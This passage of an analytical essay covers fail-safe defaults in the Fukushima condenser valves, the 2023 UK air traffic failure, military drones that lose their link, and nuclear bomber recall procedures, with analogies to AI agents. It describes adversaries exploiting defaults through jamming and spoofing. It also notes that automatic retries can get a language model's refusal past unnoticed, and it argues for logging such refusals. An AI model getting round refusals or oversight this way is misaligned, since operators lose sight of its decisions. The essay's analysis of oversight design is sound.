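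At 16:42 a water-level gauge started working again for a few minutes, and by 16:56 it showed that the level had fallen by 60 centimetres. At 17:15 engineers in the site's emergency centre estimated that the water would reach the top of the fuel in an hour. According to the inquiry, nobody there or at TEPCO's headquarters connected the falling water with the condenser. The operators began to suspect the condenser, though, and prepared a diesel-driven pump, but it could not inject water until someone lowered the pressure in the reactor.

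At 18:18 two indicator lamps came back on and showed valves 2A and 3A closed. The crew now suspected that the fail-safe had closed them, and opened both. Only a little steam appeared. The crew feared that the tank was short of water and that uncooled steam could break the pipes, so they closed 3A again seven minutes later. The emergency centre had heard at 18:18 that the valves were open but did not learn that the crew had closed 3A again, so it assumed that both were still open and the condenser was working.

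By the engineers' estimate, the time to harm without cooling was a little over two and a half hours, from about 15:37 to 18:15. The crew discovered that the valves were closed at 18:18. A working condenser could have cooled the reactor for at least six hours, and longer if someone had refilled the tanks. That might not have saved the reactor, since fire engines did not begin to inject water until about 04:00 the next morning. But it would have given the crew most of the evening to find another source of cooling before the fuel overheated.

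### Why the valves had that default

The designers had good reason to make the valves close. The condenser's pipes carry steam from the reactor out through the containment. If one breaks outside, radioactive steam escapes into the building and the reactor loses the water that covers its fuel. The leak continues until something closes the pipe. Waiting for a manager to approve the closure, or for a technician to confirm that the sensor is working, could make the accident much worse.

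Treating a lost signal as a pipe break is also reasonable. A detector without power cannot detect a break, and the event that cut its power may also have damaged the pipe. This was a real possibility at Unit 1, which had just gone through a magnitude 9.0 earthquake. The Japanese inquiry found that a serious rupture was very unlikely, but only after comparing pressure charts, alarm records and testimony months later, an analysis the operators did not have that night.

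The closed position protects one safety function at the expense of another. Under the IAEA's scheme, a reactor must control the nuclear reaction, remove heat and confine radioactive material. Inserting the control rods achieved the first. Closing the condenser valves, which was meant to keep radioactive steam inside the plant, helped confinement but sacrificed heat removal. Without heat removal, the fuel melted and confinement later failed too, so closing the valves contributed to a much larger release.

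Whether closing the valves is the better default depends on what other cooling is available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving a broken pipe open causes a loss of 100 units, while closing the valves on a sound pipe causes a loss of 2 if other cooling systems work and 100 if none do. For simplicity, closing them on a broken pipe causes no loss, an assumption that favours closing. Closing then has the lower expected loss if the chance of a break is above about 2% when other cooling works, but only if it is above 50% when none does. The closing logic did not distinguish between these cases and responded the same way whether one circuit or the whole unit lost power.

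Unit 2 offers a partial comparison. Its cooling system was different and used the reactor's own steam to drive a pump. The crew restarted the system at 15:39, just before the unit lost power, and then could not tell whether it was still running. The emergency centre worried more about Unit 2 than about Unit 1. A team reached the equipment at 02:55 the next morning, more than eleven hours after the restart, and found it working. In that power failure, it was better for the cooling system to keep running, although the comparison proves little about pipe breaks, and Unit 2's fuel also melted in the end.

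A different design could distinguish a lost power supply from a real break. The circuit could report the lost supply as a separate fault, or the logic could require a second sign of a break, such as heat in the room outside the containment, before closing the valves. Either change would delay closing the valves after a real break if the power failed at the same time, and an earthquake can cause both. A designer might accept that risk for a reactor that depends on its condenser but reject it for one with several other ways to cool the fuel.

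The grid company could easily write a rule with the same flaw, such as one that locks every remotely controlled switch when the agent's security monitor stops reporting. The rule is a sensible precaution because an intruder who hijacks the agent may disable the monitor first. But the storm that damaged the substation could also cut the monitor's data line after step six. If the engineers use the same remote controls as the agent, the lock would remove the fallback and leave one line overloaded.

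A narrower rule would lock only the agent's access and leave the engineers' controls working. The control-room screen should show whether the monitor has reported an intrusion or has stopped reporting. The engineers also need a way to check the switches without relying on the same data line. For every such rule, the company should list the other events that could trigger it and test whether the network can tolerate the resulting position in each case.

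## The UK air traffic failure of August 2023: a system that stopped itself

On August 28, 2023, a computer system at NATS, the company that controls air traffic over the UK, shut itself down because a valid flight plan looked like corrupt data. A similar false alarm closed the cooling valves at Fukushima, where a power failure looked like a broken pipe. The NATS shutdown endangered no aircraft, but it lasted about six hours on one of the busiest days of the year and disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 people. The software followed fixed rules and contained no AI.

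The UK's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), appointed an outside panel to investigate. The panel's findings are in the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). NATS carried out its own *Major Incident Investigation*.

### How a valid plan produced an impossible route

Before a flight, the airline files a plan that gives the aircraft's type, speed and route. The route includes waypoints, which are positions with short letter codes. Eurocontrol, the body that coordinates air traffic across Europe, converts the plan to a standard format, adds more waypoints and sends it to each country that needs it. At NATS, a system called FPRSA-R picks out the UK part of the route and translates it for an older system, which supplies the controllers' screens. Controllers need this information to identify aircraft and see where flight paths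 may conflict.

The plan that caused the failure was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It contained two lists of waypoints, the airline's original and Eurocontrol's longer version. FPRSA-R searched them as follows:

1. It found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace, APSOV.
2. It found the exit point, SITET, in the longer list. SITET was not in the airline's list, so the software rejected it.
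3. It tried the next waypoint, ETRAT, which was also missing from the airline's list.
4. It tried the one after that, DVL, which stands for Deauville in France. The airline's list did contain DVL, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

The software had now placed the flight's exit from UK airspace in North Dakota, at a point on the route before its entry. The airline had made no mistake, because the rules do not require a flight plan to name the exit point. More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another, and international standards require duplicates to be far apart to prevent confusion. These two were about 4,000 nautical miles apart, which would have been obvious to a person with a map, but the software matched the codes without considering distance.

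NATS had foreseen the problem of duplicate codes. Its design guide described logic that would have dealt with this plan, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, missed that part when it wrote the code. The tests did not reveal the omission. According to NATS, the tests used large volumes of historic and simulated plans, but the failure occurred only when six details of a route coincided.

### Why the backup stopped as well

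FPRSA-R detected that the route made no sense, raised a critical exception (an error of last resort) and disconnected itself from the controllers' system. A preliminary report by NATS (2023), published a week after the failure, defended the principle that software should stop and leave the matter to people when it can't verify flight data, because that data is critical to safety. Wrong data can also be more dangerous than missing data, because a controller may not notice a wrong route but will know a plan is missing when the pilot calls.

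A backup system then took over. It had its own power supply and data feed and was in a separate equipment room, but it ran the same software. It received the same plan, found the same impossible route and disconnected itself too. Less than 20 seconds after the plan arrived, NATS could no longer process flight plans automatically.

NATS and Frequentis Comsoft told the CAA's panel that the backup was mainly for hardware failures, and it would probably have worked against those. But a backup system, like a redundant autopilot, does not help when one cause disables both units. NATS uses different software in the main and backup versions of its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio. It had not done this for flight plans because of the cost of developing and checking a second program, and neither company knew of an air traffic provider that had.

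A second program might have helped. The mistake was in the code, not the design guide, so another team working from the same guide could have included the missing logic. But keeping the backup from receiving the plan that had just stopped the main system would also have worked, and would have been much simpler. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the designers should have done this.

### The fallback and the search for the fault

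The controllers' system always held flight data for the next four hours, so their screens did not go blank. But the stored data became less accurate as aircraft changed their routes, speeds and departure times. Staff had to type in the changes by hand, and NATS estimated that after about two hours there would be too many for them to keep up. Harm could therefore begin in about half the time the four-hour store suggested. NATS found that staff had different ideas of how much time there was, and some expected not to need traffic restrictions until near the end of the four hours.

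Staff could enter about 60 flight plans an hour manually, while the automatic system handled 700 to 800 an hour at busy times. The main control centre had seven terminals available. The data came out of a single printer in a different format from usual, so staff had to translate it. Terminals at the second centre, in Scotland, were of little use because staff there had not trained to enter full plans. NATS had designed manual entry to correct the few plans that the software rejected on a normal day and to keep flights safe in a failure, not to replace the automatic system.

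NATS had Eurocontrol limit departures to match traffic to this capacity. The limits could hold aircraft on the ground in Europe, but not those already flying or those leaving from more distant airports. Staff therefore prioritized updating flights in the air over entering plans for flights that had not left.

| Time | Search for the fault | Limit on flights per hour |
|---|---|---:|
| 08:32 | Both systems stop | None |
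| 08:59 | On-site engineers try a restart | None |
| 10:12 | On-call specialist agrees to come in | None |
| 11:00 | Remote and on-site work continues | 360 |
| 11:47 | Specialist arrives and tries full restarts | 360 |
| 12:39 | NATS contacts the manufacturer | 60 |
| 12:58 | Manufacturer has the faulty message isolated | 60 |
| 13:00 | Work to restore the system continues | 30 |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | 30 |
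| 18:03 | System working normally | Lifted |

The restarts failed because a separate message system kept each plan at the front of its queue until FPRSA-R acknowledged it. FPRSA-R had shut down before it could acknowledge the Paris plan, so each time the connection came back, the message system sent the plan again and FPRSA-R shut down again, as both were designed to do.

The engineers had created a second queue to hold back new messages and believed nothing was reaching FPRSA-R, so they ruled out a single bad plan and looked for a more complicated fault. Frequentis Comsoft had built both systems and knew how they worked together. Nineteen minutes after the first call, it told the operator to move the waiting messages to a separate queue. Nobody yet understood why the plan had caused the failure, but isolating it was enough to start the recovery.

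NATS could have made that call hours earlier. Its engineers followed the procedure, which had them try one level of expertise after another but set no time limit for each. NATS calculated that a solution would likely have come at 11:23 if the specialist had not had to travel for about an hour and a half. That would have been too late to prevent the first restrictions but would probably have shortened the tightest ones. A fallback that is useful for only about two hours needs an escalation procedure with time limits that fit within those two hours.

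### What the halt protected and what it cost

NATS checked radar records and safety reports from that day and found no flight safety events caused by the failure. The halt kept the impossible route off the controllers' screens, and the restrictions kept their workload manageable. About three quarters of the planned flights still operated.

NATS initially estimated that more than 1,500 flights were cancelled on the day of the failure, with more cancelled the next day. The CAA estimates that about 300,000 passengers had flights cancelled, another 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours, and at least 300,000 more had shorter delays. Aircraft and crews were in the wrong places, and some passengers did not get home until the following weekend. The panel estimated that the failure cost airlines about £65 million, and £75 million to £100 million in total.

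The halted system was safe for aircraft but not for everyone who depended on it. Passengers could not reach medication in their checked suitcases, and one disabled passenger, who had to stand for long periods at a Portuguese airport, had not fully recovered months later. One airline's representative told the panel, "Safety cannot be an excuse for inefficiency." NATS acknowledges that its restrictions move risk from the air to the ground, where airports and airlines have to manage it.

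NATS chose the system's default but paid little of the resulting cost. It expected a penalty of about £1.8 million for missing its delay targets, roughly 2% of the total cost. NATS argued that a larger liability could discourage it from restricting traffic when safety required it. The panel disagreed because the law, NATS's licence and its culture already put safety first. The panel recommended stronger incentives to keep the service running, but it did not recommend making NATS pay for all the disruption, which could have been out of proportion to its revenue.

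The regulator, the CAA, had also concentrated on safety. It had chosen not to audit any of the upgrades to FPRSA-R, partly because it judged that a failure would have little effect on safety. That judgement proved correct, but the CAA did not normally consider how much traffic a fallback could handle when choosing which systems to audit, and the panel recommended that it should.

### What changed afterwards

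NATS immediately set up a filter to catch similar flight plans and installed a software correction overnight on September 18–19, 2023. It also changed the restart procedure, after a missing password database helped delay the recovery, and began working out when engineers should call for more help. NATS describes the correction as a remedy for this and similar route problems, but does not describe a general way to isolate other plans that the software cannot process.

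The panel made 34 recommendations, many of them about passengers' rights. The main ones for NATS were to review its fallback, software checks and use of identical backups, match the engineers on site to the level of traffic, and warn airlines earlier. The panel also wanted the industry to rehearse major failures regularly.

It did not ask for a full manual replacement. NATS estimated that restoring 80% of the automatic capacity by hand would take about 200 more staff and cost £10.75 million a year, and that so much typing would introduce dangerous errors. Even if the extra staff prevented all the losses from a failure like the one in 2023, they would pay for themselves only if such failures happened at least once every seven to nine years. Isolating the faulty flight plan is a more promising way to reduce the damage.

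### Setting one plan aside

Under the alternative default, FPRSA-R would have sent the Paris plan to a person and continued with the next one. NATS told the panel that this was not possible because the error stopped the software from finishing the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue. That explains the program's behaviour but doesn't justify designing it that way.

In tests in June 2024, NATS found that the original 2018 version of FPRSA-R had a separate check that would have caught the nonsensical route, so the software would have passed the plan to staff and kept running. Frequentis Comsoft largely rewrote the software in 2021, and the new version lacked the check. NATS had not known the check existed, so it could not have noticed the loss.

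This discovery also makes the system's record less reassuring. FPRSA-R had processed more than 15 million plans, and NATS was certain that none had had these characteristics. But until the rewrite, such a plan could have gone to staff without stopping the system. Even 15 million plans without a stoppage, like the grid agent's fifty runs without an accident, would not have ruled out a stoppage rate high enough to matter. If the system stopped once in every five million plans, or about once every 20 months, it would still have a one-in-twenty chance of processing 15 million without stopping.

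NATS also objected that the software could not determine whether one plan was bad or many were. A fault in the stored map of UK airspace, for example, could make every route wrong, and the first impossible route might be the first sign of it. To check for such a fault, the software would have to process a test plan with a known answer before continuing. It could also count the plans it sets aside. Staff who can enter 60 plans an hour could clear ten in about ten minutes, so the software might continue after setting aside up to ten in an hour and halt at the eleventh.

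Frequentis Comsoft explained that later messages can overwrite earlier ones, and that an update may be corrupted if the original is missing. The software would therefore have to hold back every later message about the same flight, and a person would have to enter the plan before the aircraft arrived. The Paris flight was already in the air, about four hours from UK airspace, which left plenty of time to enter one plan but not hundreds.

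Even with these precautions, quarantine catches only the errors that the software detects. If the wrong DVL had produced a plausible route, the plan would have gone through to the controllers. Someone should therefore find out why a plan failed and check whether similar ones have already passed. The four-hour store helps, because many of those flights would not yet have reached a controller.

An AI system that works through a queue can fail in the same way. Suppose a customs agency uses a model to check cargo declarations, and the model refuses to process one. If software keeps resubmitting that declaration, to the same model or to a standby copy, the declaration could block the queue as the Paris plan did. The agency could reasonably set it aside if the other declarations do not depend on it. The grid company could not set aside its seventh switching step, because the eighth depends on it.

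Retrying is riskier with a language model than it was with FPRSA-R, which gave the same result every time. A model's answers can vary, so the declaration might go through on the third attempt, and nobody would learn that the model had refused twice. The agency's software should record the refusal and the model's stated reason, and keep the declaration out of the queue until an official has read both.

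## Military drones that lose contact with their operators

A flight plan stopped the UK's air traffic software by accident, and nobody stood to gain from it. A military drone can also lose its radio link by accident, because of a hill, a storm or a broken antenna, but an enemy can cut the link on purpose with a jammer, a transmitter that drowns the signal in noise. Whoever programs the drone's response to a lost link therefore decides what an enemy can make the drone do by jamming it.

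### What the aircraft does on its own

Short interruptions are common, so the flight software waits for a set period before it treats the link as lost. It then runs a routine that the operators loaded earlier. For a large drone, a typical routine has these steps:

1. Hold the present course briefly, in case the link returns.
2. Climb, so that hills no longer block the signal.
3. Fly to a chosen point and circle there for a set time.
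4. Fly home by a set route and land, if the aircraft can land itself.
5. If it cannot reach home or land, come down in a chosen place, such as the sea or an empty test range.

Small drones have simpler routines. Many hover, land where they are or fly straight back to the launch point.

The routine has to be predictable to other people as well as safe for the drone. Air traffic controllers cannot call a pilot on board, so they clear other aircraft from the path they expect the drone to take. The routine also relies on information from before the link failed. A route home that was clear at take-off may later cross a storm or an artillery barrage, so crews have to keep updating the routine during the flight.

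An armed drone needs a second default, for its weapons:

| Default on lost link | Where it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire and fly home | No attack has begun | An enemy can end the mission with a jammer |
| Break off an attack | The target may have changed, or someone else can strike it later | Troops who were relying on the strike are left exposed |
| Continue to a target that a person selected | Impact is seconds away | Nobody can call off the strike |
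| Look for a new target | The mission allows attacks without an operator | A machine chooses what to attack while nobody can intervene |

Breaking off an attack is simplest for an aircraft designed to release its weapons and fly home. A one-way attack drone is itself the weapon, so after breaking off it still has to take its explosives somewhere. It can destroy itself in the air, crash in an empty field or, if its designers allowed for this, disarm and land.

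A strike may also become irreversible earlier than the operator expects. The crew of a large drone can sometimes steer a laser-guided missile away from its target in the last seconds, for instance if a child walks into view. They can't do this if the link drops after launch.

### The Fire Scout near Washington

On August 2, 2010, the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from an airfield in southern Maryland. The aircraft should have flown back and landed by itself. Instead it flew about 23 miles north-northwest and entered the restricted airspace around Washington, coming within about 40 miles of the city. The operators switched to another ground control station, regained the link and brought the aircraft back undamaged. The Navy blamed a software fault that kept the Fire Scout from following its programmed procedure, and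 grounded the other Fire Scouts while it investigated.

The Navy had chosen a sensible default, but it did not run. Operators seldom need a lost-link routine, so a fault in it can stay hidden through many normal flights. The only way to find such a fault before a real loss of contact is to cut the link deliberately, over an empty range, in each phase of flight.

The ground crew also had little time. At 100 knots, the Fire Scout would have covered the remaining 40 miles in about 20 minutes. The second control station worked as a fallback because the fault was not in the aircraft's receiver. If the receiver had failed, the only options left would have been to wait for the fuel to run out or to shoot the aircraft down.

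The US Air Force had faced that choice a year earlier, in September 2009, when operators lost control of an armed MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan and it stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country. A crewed aircraft shot it down over a remote area in the north. A fighter within reach can be a fallback for one expensive drone, but not for hundreds of cheap ones that lose contact within a few hours.

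### Continuing to the target in Ukraine

Jamming is routine in Ukraine, and losing the link with the operator is a common reason for drone attacks to fail. Drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in the war, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

The typical small attack drone sends live video to a pilot, who steers it into the target. The link is weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone descends behind trees and buildings and comes closest to any jammer that protects the target. A drone that went home whenever it lost the link would turn back just before impact.

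Terminal guidance covers this last stretch. The pilot marks the target on the video. A computer on the drone stores the marked image, finds it again in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre. If the link then fails, the drone keeps flying towards what the pilot marked. At 25 metres a second, the last 500 metres take 20 seconds.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Combat results are hard to verify, and makers and users of these systems both have reasons to report good ones. But even half that improvement would explain why Ukrainian units want the technology.

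Terminal guidance is fail-operational, but only for the attack already under way. Unlike the second autopilot on a landing airliner, the tracker does not do everything the drone's pilot did. It can follow a vehicle, but it can't detect that the crew is surrendering. It can also lose the marked vehicle in smoke and lock on to a similar one nearby, so that the drone attacks a target nobody selected.

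### What the US directive requires

The main US policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. This definition explicitly includes terminal guidance, as long as the operator still decides what to attack. A drone like the Ukrainian ones would therefore count as semi-autonomous.

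The boundary depends on how precisely the operator selected the target. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An operator who marks three tanks at a crossroads has selected a target, while one who sends a drone into a forest to look for any tank of a certain model has left the selection to the drone.

The directive requires both kinds of weapon to complete an engagement within a time and an area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. A system that cannot do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), had the same rule but with only a time limit. Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 directive. In *Noteworthy* (2023), a commentary on the changes, he concludes that the department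 cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

Losing contact does not by itself trigger this default. A jammed drone that can still hit its selected target within the time and area limits may continue. Once it exceeds either limit, it has to terminate the engagement, because it can no longer ask the operator. The commander who sets the limits before launch therefore also decides how long the drone may act alone. A limit of two minutes or two hours complies with the wording if it matches what the commander intends.

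The directive's phrase "terminate the engagement" also doesn't specify where the weapon should go next. That depends on the design of each system, so an engineer or a planner has to choose a place, such as an empty field.

The 2012 directive had a second rule, specifically for lost links. It required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 text does not include this wording.

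The deletion probably changed less than it seems to. A drone that looks for new targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, and under the 2023 directive three senior officials must approve most weapons with such a mode, before formal development and again before fielding. Officials at the same level could already approve exceptions to the 2012 rule. Scharre, who says he comments only on the most significant changes, does not mention the deletion.

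Still, the old rule was more useful to an engineer because it specified what a weapon must not do after losing communications, which a test team can check by switching off the transmitter. The 2023 definition depends on what the weapon is intended to do. If a tracker jumps to the wrong vehicle after the link fails, the weapon is still classed as semi-autonomous because nobody intended the jump. The general duty to minimise failures still applies, and the directive counts jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. It also requires tests against adversaries who use realistic countermeasures.

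Under the same definition of failure, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, rather than reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". Scharre reads this as an acknowledgement that the department does not expect zero failures.

### A policy due for revision

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never been on a fixed revision cycle. There appears to be no public report that the Pentagon has issued the update, and the 2023 text is the latest published version.

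Two of the memorandum's requirements conflict when a link fails. It calls for assurance that no adversary can disable or degrade an AI system on which US forces depend, or prevent its use. If a drone aborts when jammed, an adversary can stop it by jamming the link. But the memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. Nobody can do either with a drone that flies on after losing contact. The new directive could resolve the conflict by treating limits set before launch as a form of control, as the 2023 time-and-area rule does in effect. It would then need to specify how wide those limits may be.

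Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, objected to the deadline in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing US troops by mistake. He also pointed out that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights because of an accident abroad, so adversaries have a reason to cause one by manipulating hastily fielded systems.

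In April 2026 the US military approved a revised targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg News reviewed the document and, in a report carried by NDTV, described a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter contrasts current practice, in which a person initiates actions, with future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says the speed of war may require fully autonomous systems. The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

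The official described present practice and the chapter describes a possible future, so both statements can be true. The change would matter a great deal when a drone loses its link. If a person has to start each action, jamming the link stops new attacks. But if the AI starts them and a person only monitors, jamming cuts off the person and the attacks continue unless the designers have added a rule that stops them.

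Such rules will soon apply to many more aircraft. On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, whose mission includes building up large numbers of uncrewed systems at low cost. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's target date for initial operations is October 1, 2027.

International rules are less specific. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed these weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but its meetings decide by consensus, so a single country can block a binding text. The treaty's expert group agreed in 2023 that states should, where necessary, limit the types of targets such weapons can engage and how long and where they can operate. The group's current mandate is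 to draft elements of a possible agreement for a review conference scheduled for November 2026. Limits on time and place resemble the US rule and leave the same gap, because an enemy can jam a weapon while it is still within those limits.

### Aborting or continuing

The argument for aborting a strike when the link is lost is that the operator's last view of the target becomes increasingly out of date. The law of war requires attackers to call off a strike if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, but the operator who would notice this is cut off from the drone. The argument for continuing is that the target may be firing at someone.

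This example uses invented numbers to show how the choice between striking and aborting depends on the time since the operator last saw the target. A drone is flying towards a rocket launcher that an operator selected. If the drone aborts, the launcher fires again, causing a loss of 50. If the drone strikes after the situation has changed, perhaps because the launcher has left and a family has stopped its car there, the loss is 1,000. The chance of such a change within *t* minutes of the operator's last look is 1 − e^(−*t*/60).

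| Age of the information at impact | Chance that the situation has changed | Expected loss from continuing | Loss from aborting |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 seconds | 0.6% | 6 | 50 |
| 3 minutes | 4.9% | 49 | 50 |
| 30 minutes | 39% | 393 | 50 |

Continuing is better than aborting for up to about three minutes. If the launcher is firing at troops who have no other protection, and the loss from aborting is 200, the limit rises to about 13 minutes. The limit also differs between a parked truck and a bridge because only the truck can leave, although people can still walk onto the bridge. A single time limit would therefore be wrong for most missions.

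Like the grid calculation, the table assumes that the link fails by chance. If it fails in one attack out of ten, aborting by default causes an average loss of 5 per attack. Once the enemy learns of this default and jams nine attacks out of ten, the average loss rises to 45. If the drones instead continue on information 20 seconds old, the same jamming causes an average loss of about 5, so the enemy gains little from it. Planners should judge a default that an enemy can trigger by how often the enemy will want to trigger it, and the failure rate in peacetime tests is a poor guide to that.

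If a drone continues its attack after losing contact, the enemy has other ways to exploit it. A decoy only has to fool the operator until the operator selects it as a target, because jamming can then prevent a correction. An enemy who wants an atrocity to show the world could wait until the drone has its target, move prisoners next to the target and cut the link. Gallego's warning about incidents that an adversary triggers on purpose applies here too.

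An enemy can also exploit a drone that returns home when it loses contact. In December 2011, Iran displayed a US RQ-170 stealth drone that had come down almost intact. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the drone's link to force it onto autopilot, then sent false satellite-navigation signals so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base. US officials blamed a malfunction, and nobody has proved the engineer's account. But the method he described is plausible if the enemy knows the drone's lost-link routine and can fake a signal that the routine depends on.

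Designers can combine the two defaults. The drone continues only if the operator's last look is recent enough, the target still matches the stored image and the drone is still inside its permitted area. Otherwise it goes to a place the operator chose before launch. An enemy can still exploit this, but only in the short period when continuing is allowed.

A second channel between operator and drone helps more than any change to what the drone does by default when it loses contact. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. The cable limits range and can snag or break, but while it holds, the pilot can watch the target until impact and can still steer the drone away.

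Under the 2012 wording, a drone classed as a semi-autonomous weapon could attack the jammer only if an operator had already selected that jammer. Telling it to attack any jammer it meets would leave the selection to the drone, and the interference could be coming from a transmitter on a hospital roof.

### Defences that fire unless someone objects

Some weapons have the opposite default, acting unless an operator vetoes, because the attack arrives faster than a person can approve a response. Scharre's examples are the US Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot air defence system, which have modes with varying levels of autonomy. In the most automatic modes, the system detects an incoming missile, classifies it and fires, while an operator watches and has very little time to intervene.

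One operator may not have time to approve every interception when several missiles arrive together. The curve of the earth hides a missile flying at 5 metres from a ship's radar 20 metres above the sea until the missile is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, it arrives about 90 seconds later. An operator could approve one interception in that time, but if eight missiles arrive together and each approval takes 15 seconds, the eighth approval comes after two minutes, when the ship has already been hit.

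The directive calls these two situations time-critical and saturation attacks. It lets an operator-supervised autonomous weapon defend a base or a crewed vehicle against them without the senior review that most other autonomous weapons need. The weapon may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, which includes an aircraft with a pilot inside. The directive's 2012 version instead excluded people as targets, which Scharre considers the same rule in substance.

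The permission suits short-warning attacks because the four questions asked of every default all have unusual answers there. Harm is only a minute or two away, which is too little time for a person to judge each missile in a large attack. A fast object heading for a warship is also easier to identify than a truck in a town, so the system is less likely to fire on the wrong target, though doing so is still irreversible. With an hour's warning, most of this no longer holds. The operator could check the target, so treating the operator's silence as consent would bring no worthwhile benefit.

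Operators can make mistakes even when they respond in time. In March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at radars, and that the Tornado's identification signal was not working. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They launched the missile themselves, but had little besides the system's classification to go on. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked much of the wider picture of the airspace. An operator with a veto needs that kind of independent information to judge whether the system is wrong.

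The 2023 directive loosened the restriction to short-warning attacks. It extends the exemption from senior review to supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and Scharre points out that this added exemption is not limited to time-critical or saturation attacks. The new text also permits networked defence, in which the weapon may be far from the people it protects. Under the old rule, Scharre explains, people were close enough to shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand.

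If a defensive weapon fires unless its operator objects, moving the operator elsewhere creates a new danger. Jamming the link would make a weapon that waits for approval stop, but this one would keep firing with nobody able to object. The directive's definitions seem to rule that out, because a supervised weapon must let operators intervene "in the event of a weapon system failure" before the damage becomes unacceptable, and the directive lists jamming among such failures. A remote gun that stopped firing when it lost its only link would meet the definition, but an attacker could then choose when to leave the vessel undefended. The designer could add a second link or station someone within reach of the off switch. If neither is possible, the gun could keep firing for a few minutes, only at objects with the speed and course of a missile, provided that the senior officials had reviewed it as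 a weapon that sometimes has no supervisor.

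## Nuclear forces when no order arrives

A nuclear force can lose contact for the same reasons as a drone, but the person it can no longer reach may be the only one allowed to order an attack. Silence might mean that the leader has decided to do nothing, that a transmitter has broken or that an enemy has destroyed the government. Nuclear planners want weapons that always work when a legitimate order comes and never work otherwise, which they call the always/never dilemma. A rule for silence has to favour one of these requirements over the other, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union chose differently.

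| | US bombers, late 1950s | British submarines | Soviet Perimeter system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What silence means | Turn back | Read the prime minister's letter, if Britain appears to be destroyed | A duty crew may launch, if the system is switched on and its sensors show a nuclear attack |
| Telling silence from a broken radio | Unnecessary, since the crew turns back either way | The crew looks for other signs that Britain still functions | Sensors must also detect nuclear explosions |
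| Who decides | The national leadership | The prime minister in advance, or the submarine's commander | Probably the duty crew, though accounts conflict |
| Error the design accepts | Failure to retaliate | Either one, depending on the letter | Launch by mistake |

### Bombers that turned back

In the late 1950s the US Air Force feared that Soviet missiles would destroy its bombers on the ground before anyone had decided how to respond. Launching the bombers at the first warning would save them, but the warning might be false. The top-secret 1958 *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* (Joint Chiefs of Staff) describes a procedure called Fail Safe, which let bombers take off without committing them to attack. Before take-off, each crew learned the point on its route at which it had to turn for home unless it had received the "go" word. The Air Force later called the procedure positive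 control.

According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, the turning point varied with every mission, and a crew ordered to continue still had to check the order with its base and put it through several cross-checks. This is hold-for-approval with a check on who is giving the approval. Crews had to authenticate an order to continue but not the absence of one, because a false order was the main way the procedure could cause an attack by mistake.

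The crews had some way to notice a dead radio. During a 1958 trial called Head Start, B-52 bombers with nuclear weapons flew continuously from a base in Maine for three months. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, says headquarters sent them frequent coded messages that needed no answer, while a different type of message would have committed them to combat. A crew that stopped hearing the routine messages had reason to suspect its receiver. The main attraction of this default is that the crew had to do the same thing whether or not it suspected a fault.

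The memorandum reports that the "go" word had reached 95% of the aircraft in tests. Suppose 100 bombers take off. If the attack is real and the leadership orders retaliation, about five miss the word and go home, which makes the retaliation slightly weaker. Now suppose bombers continued unless someone recalled them, and the recall message were equally reliable. After a false alarm, about five bombers would miss the recall, attack the Soviet Union and start a nuclear war.

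The 95% comes from peacetime tests, and the Air Force expected better equipment to bring it close to 100%. But nuclear explosions can disrupt long-range radio, so in a real war many bombers might have missed the "go" word for the same reason. An enemy who knew the rule could also have tried to jam the word, a risk the memorandum does not discuss.

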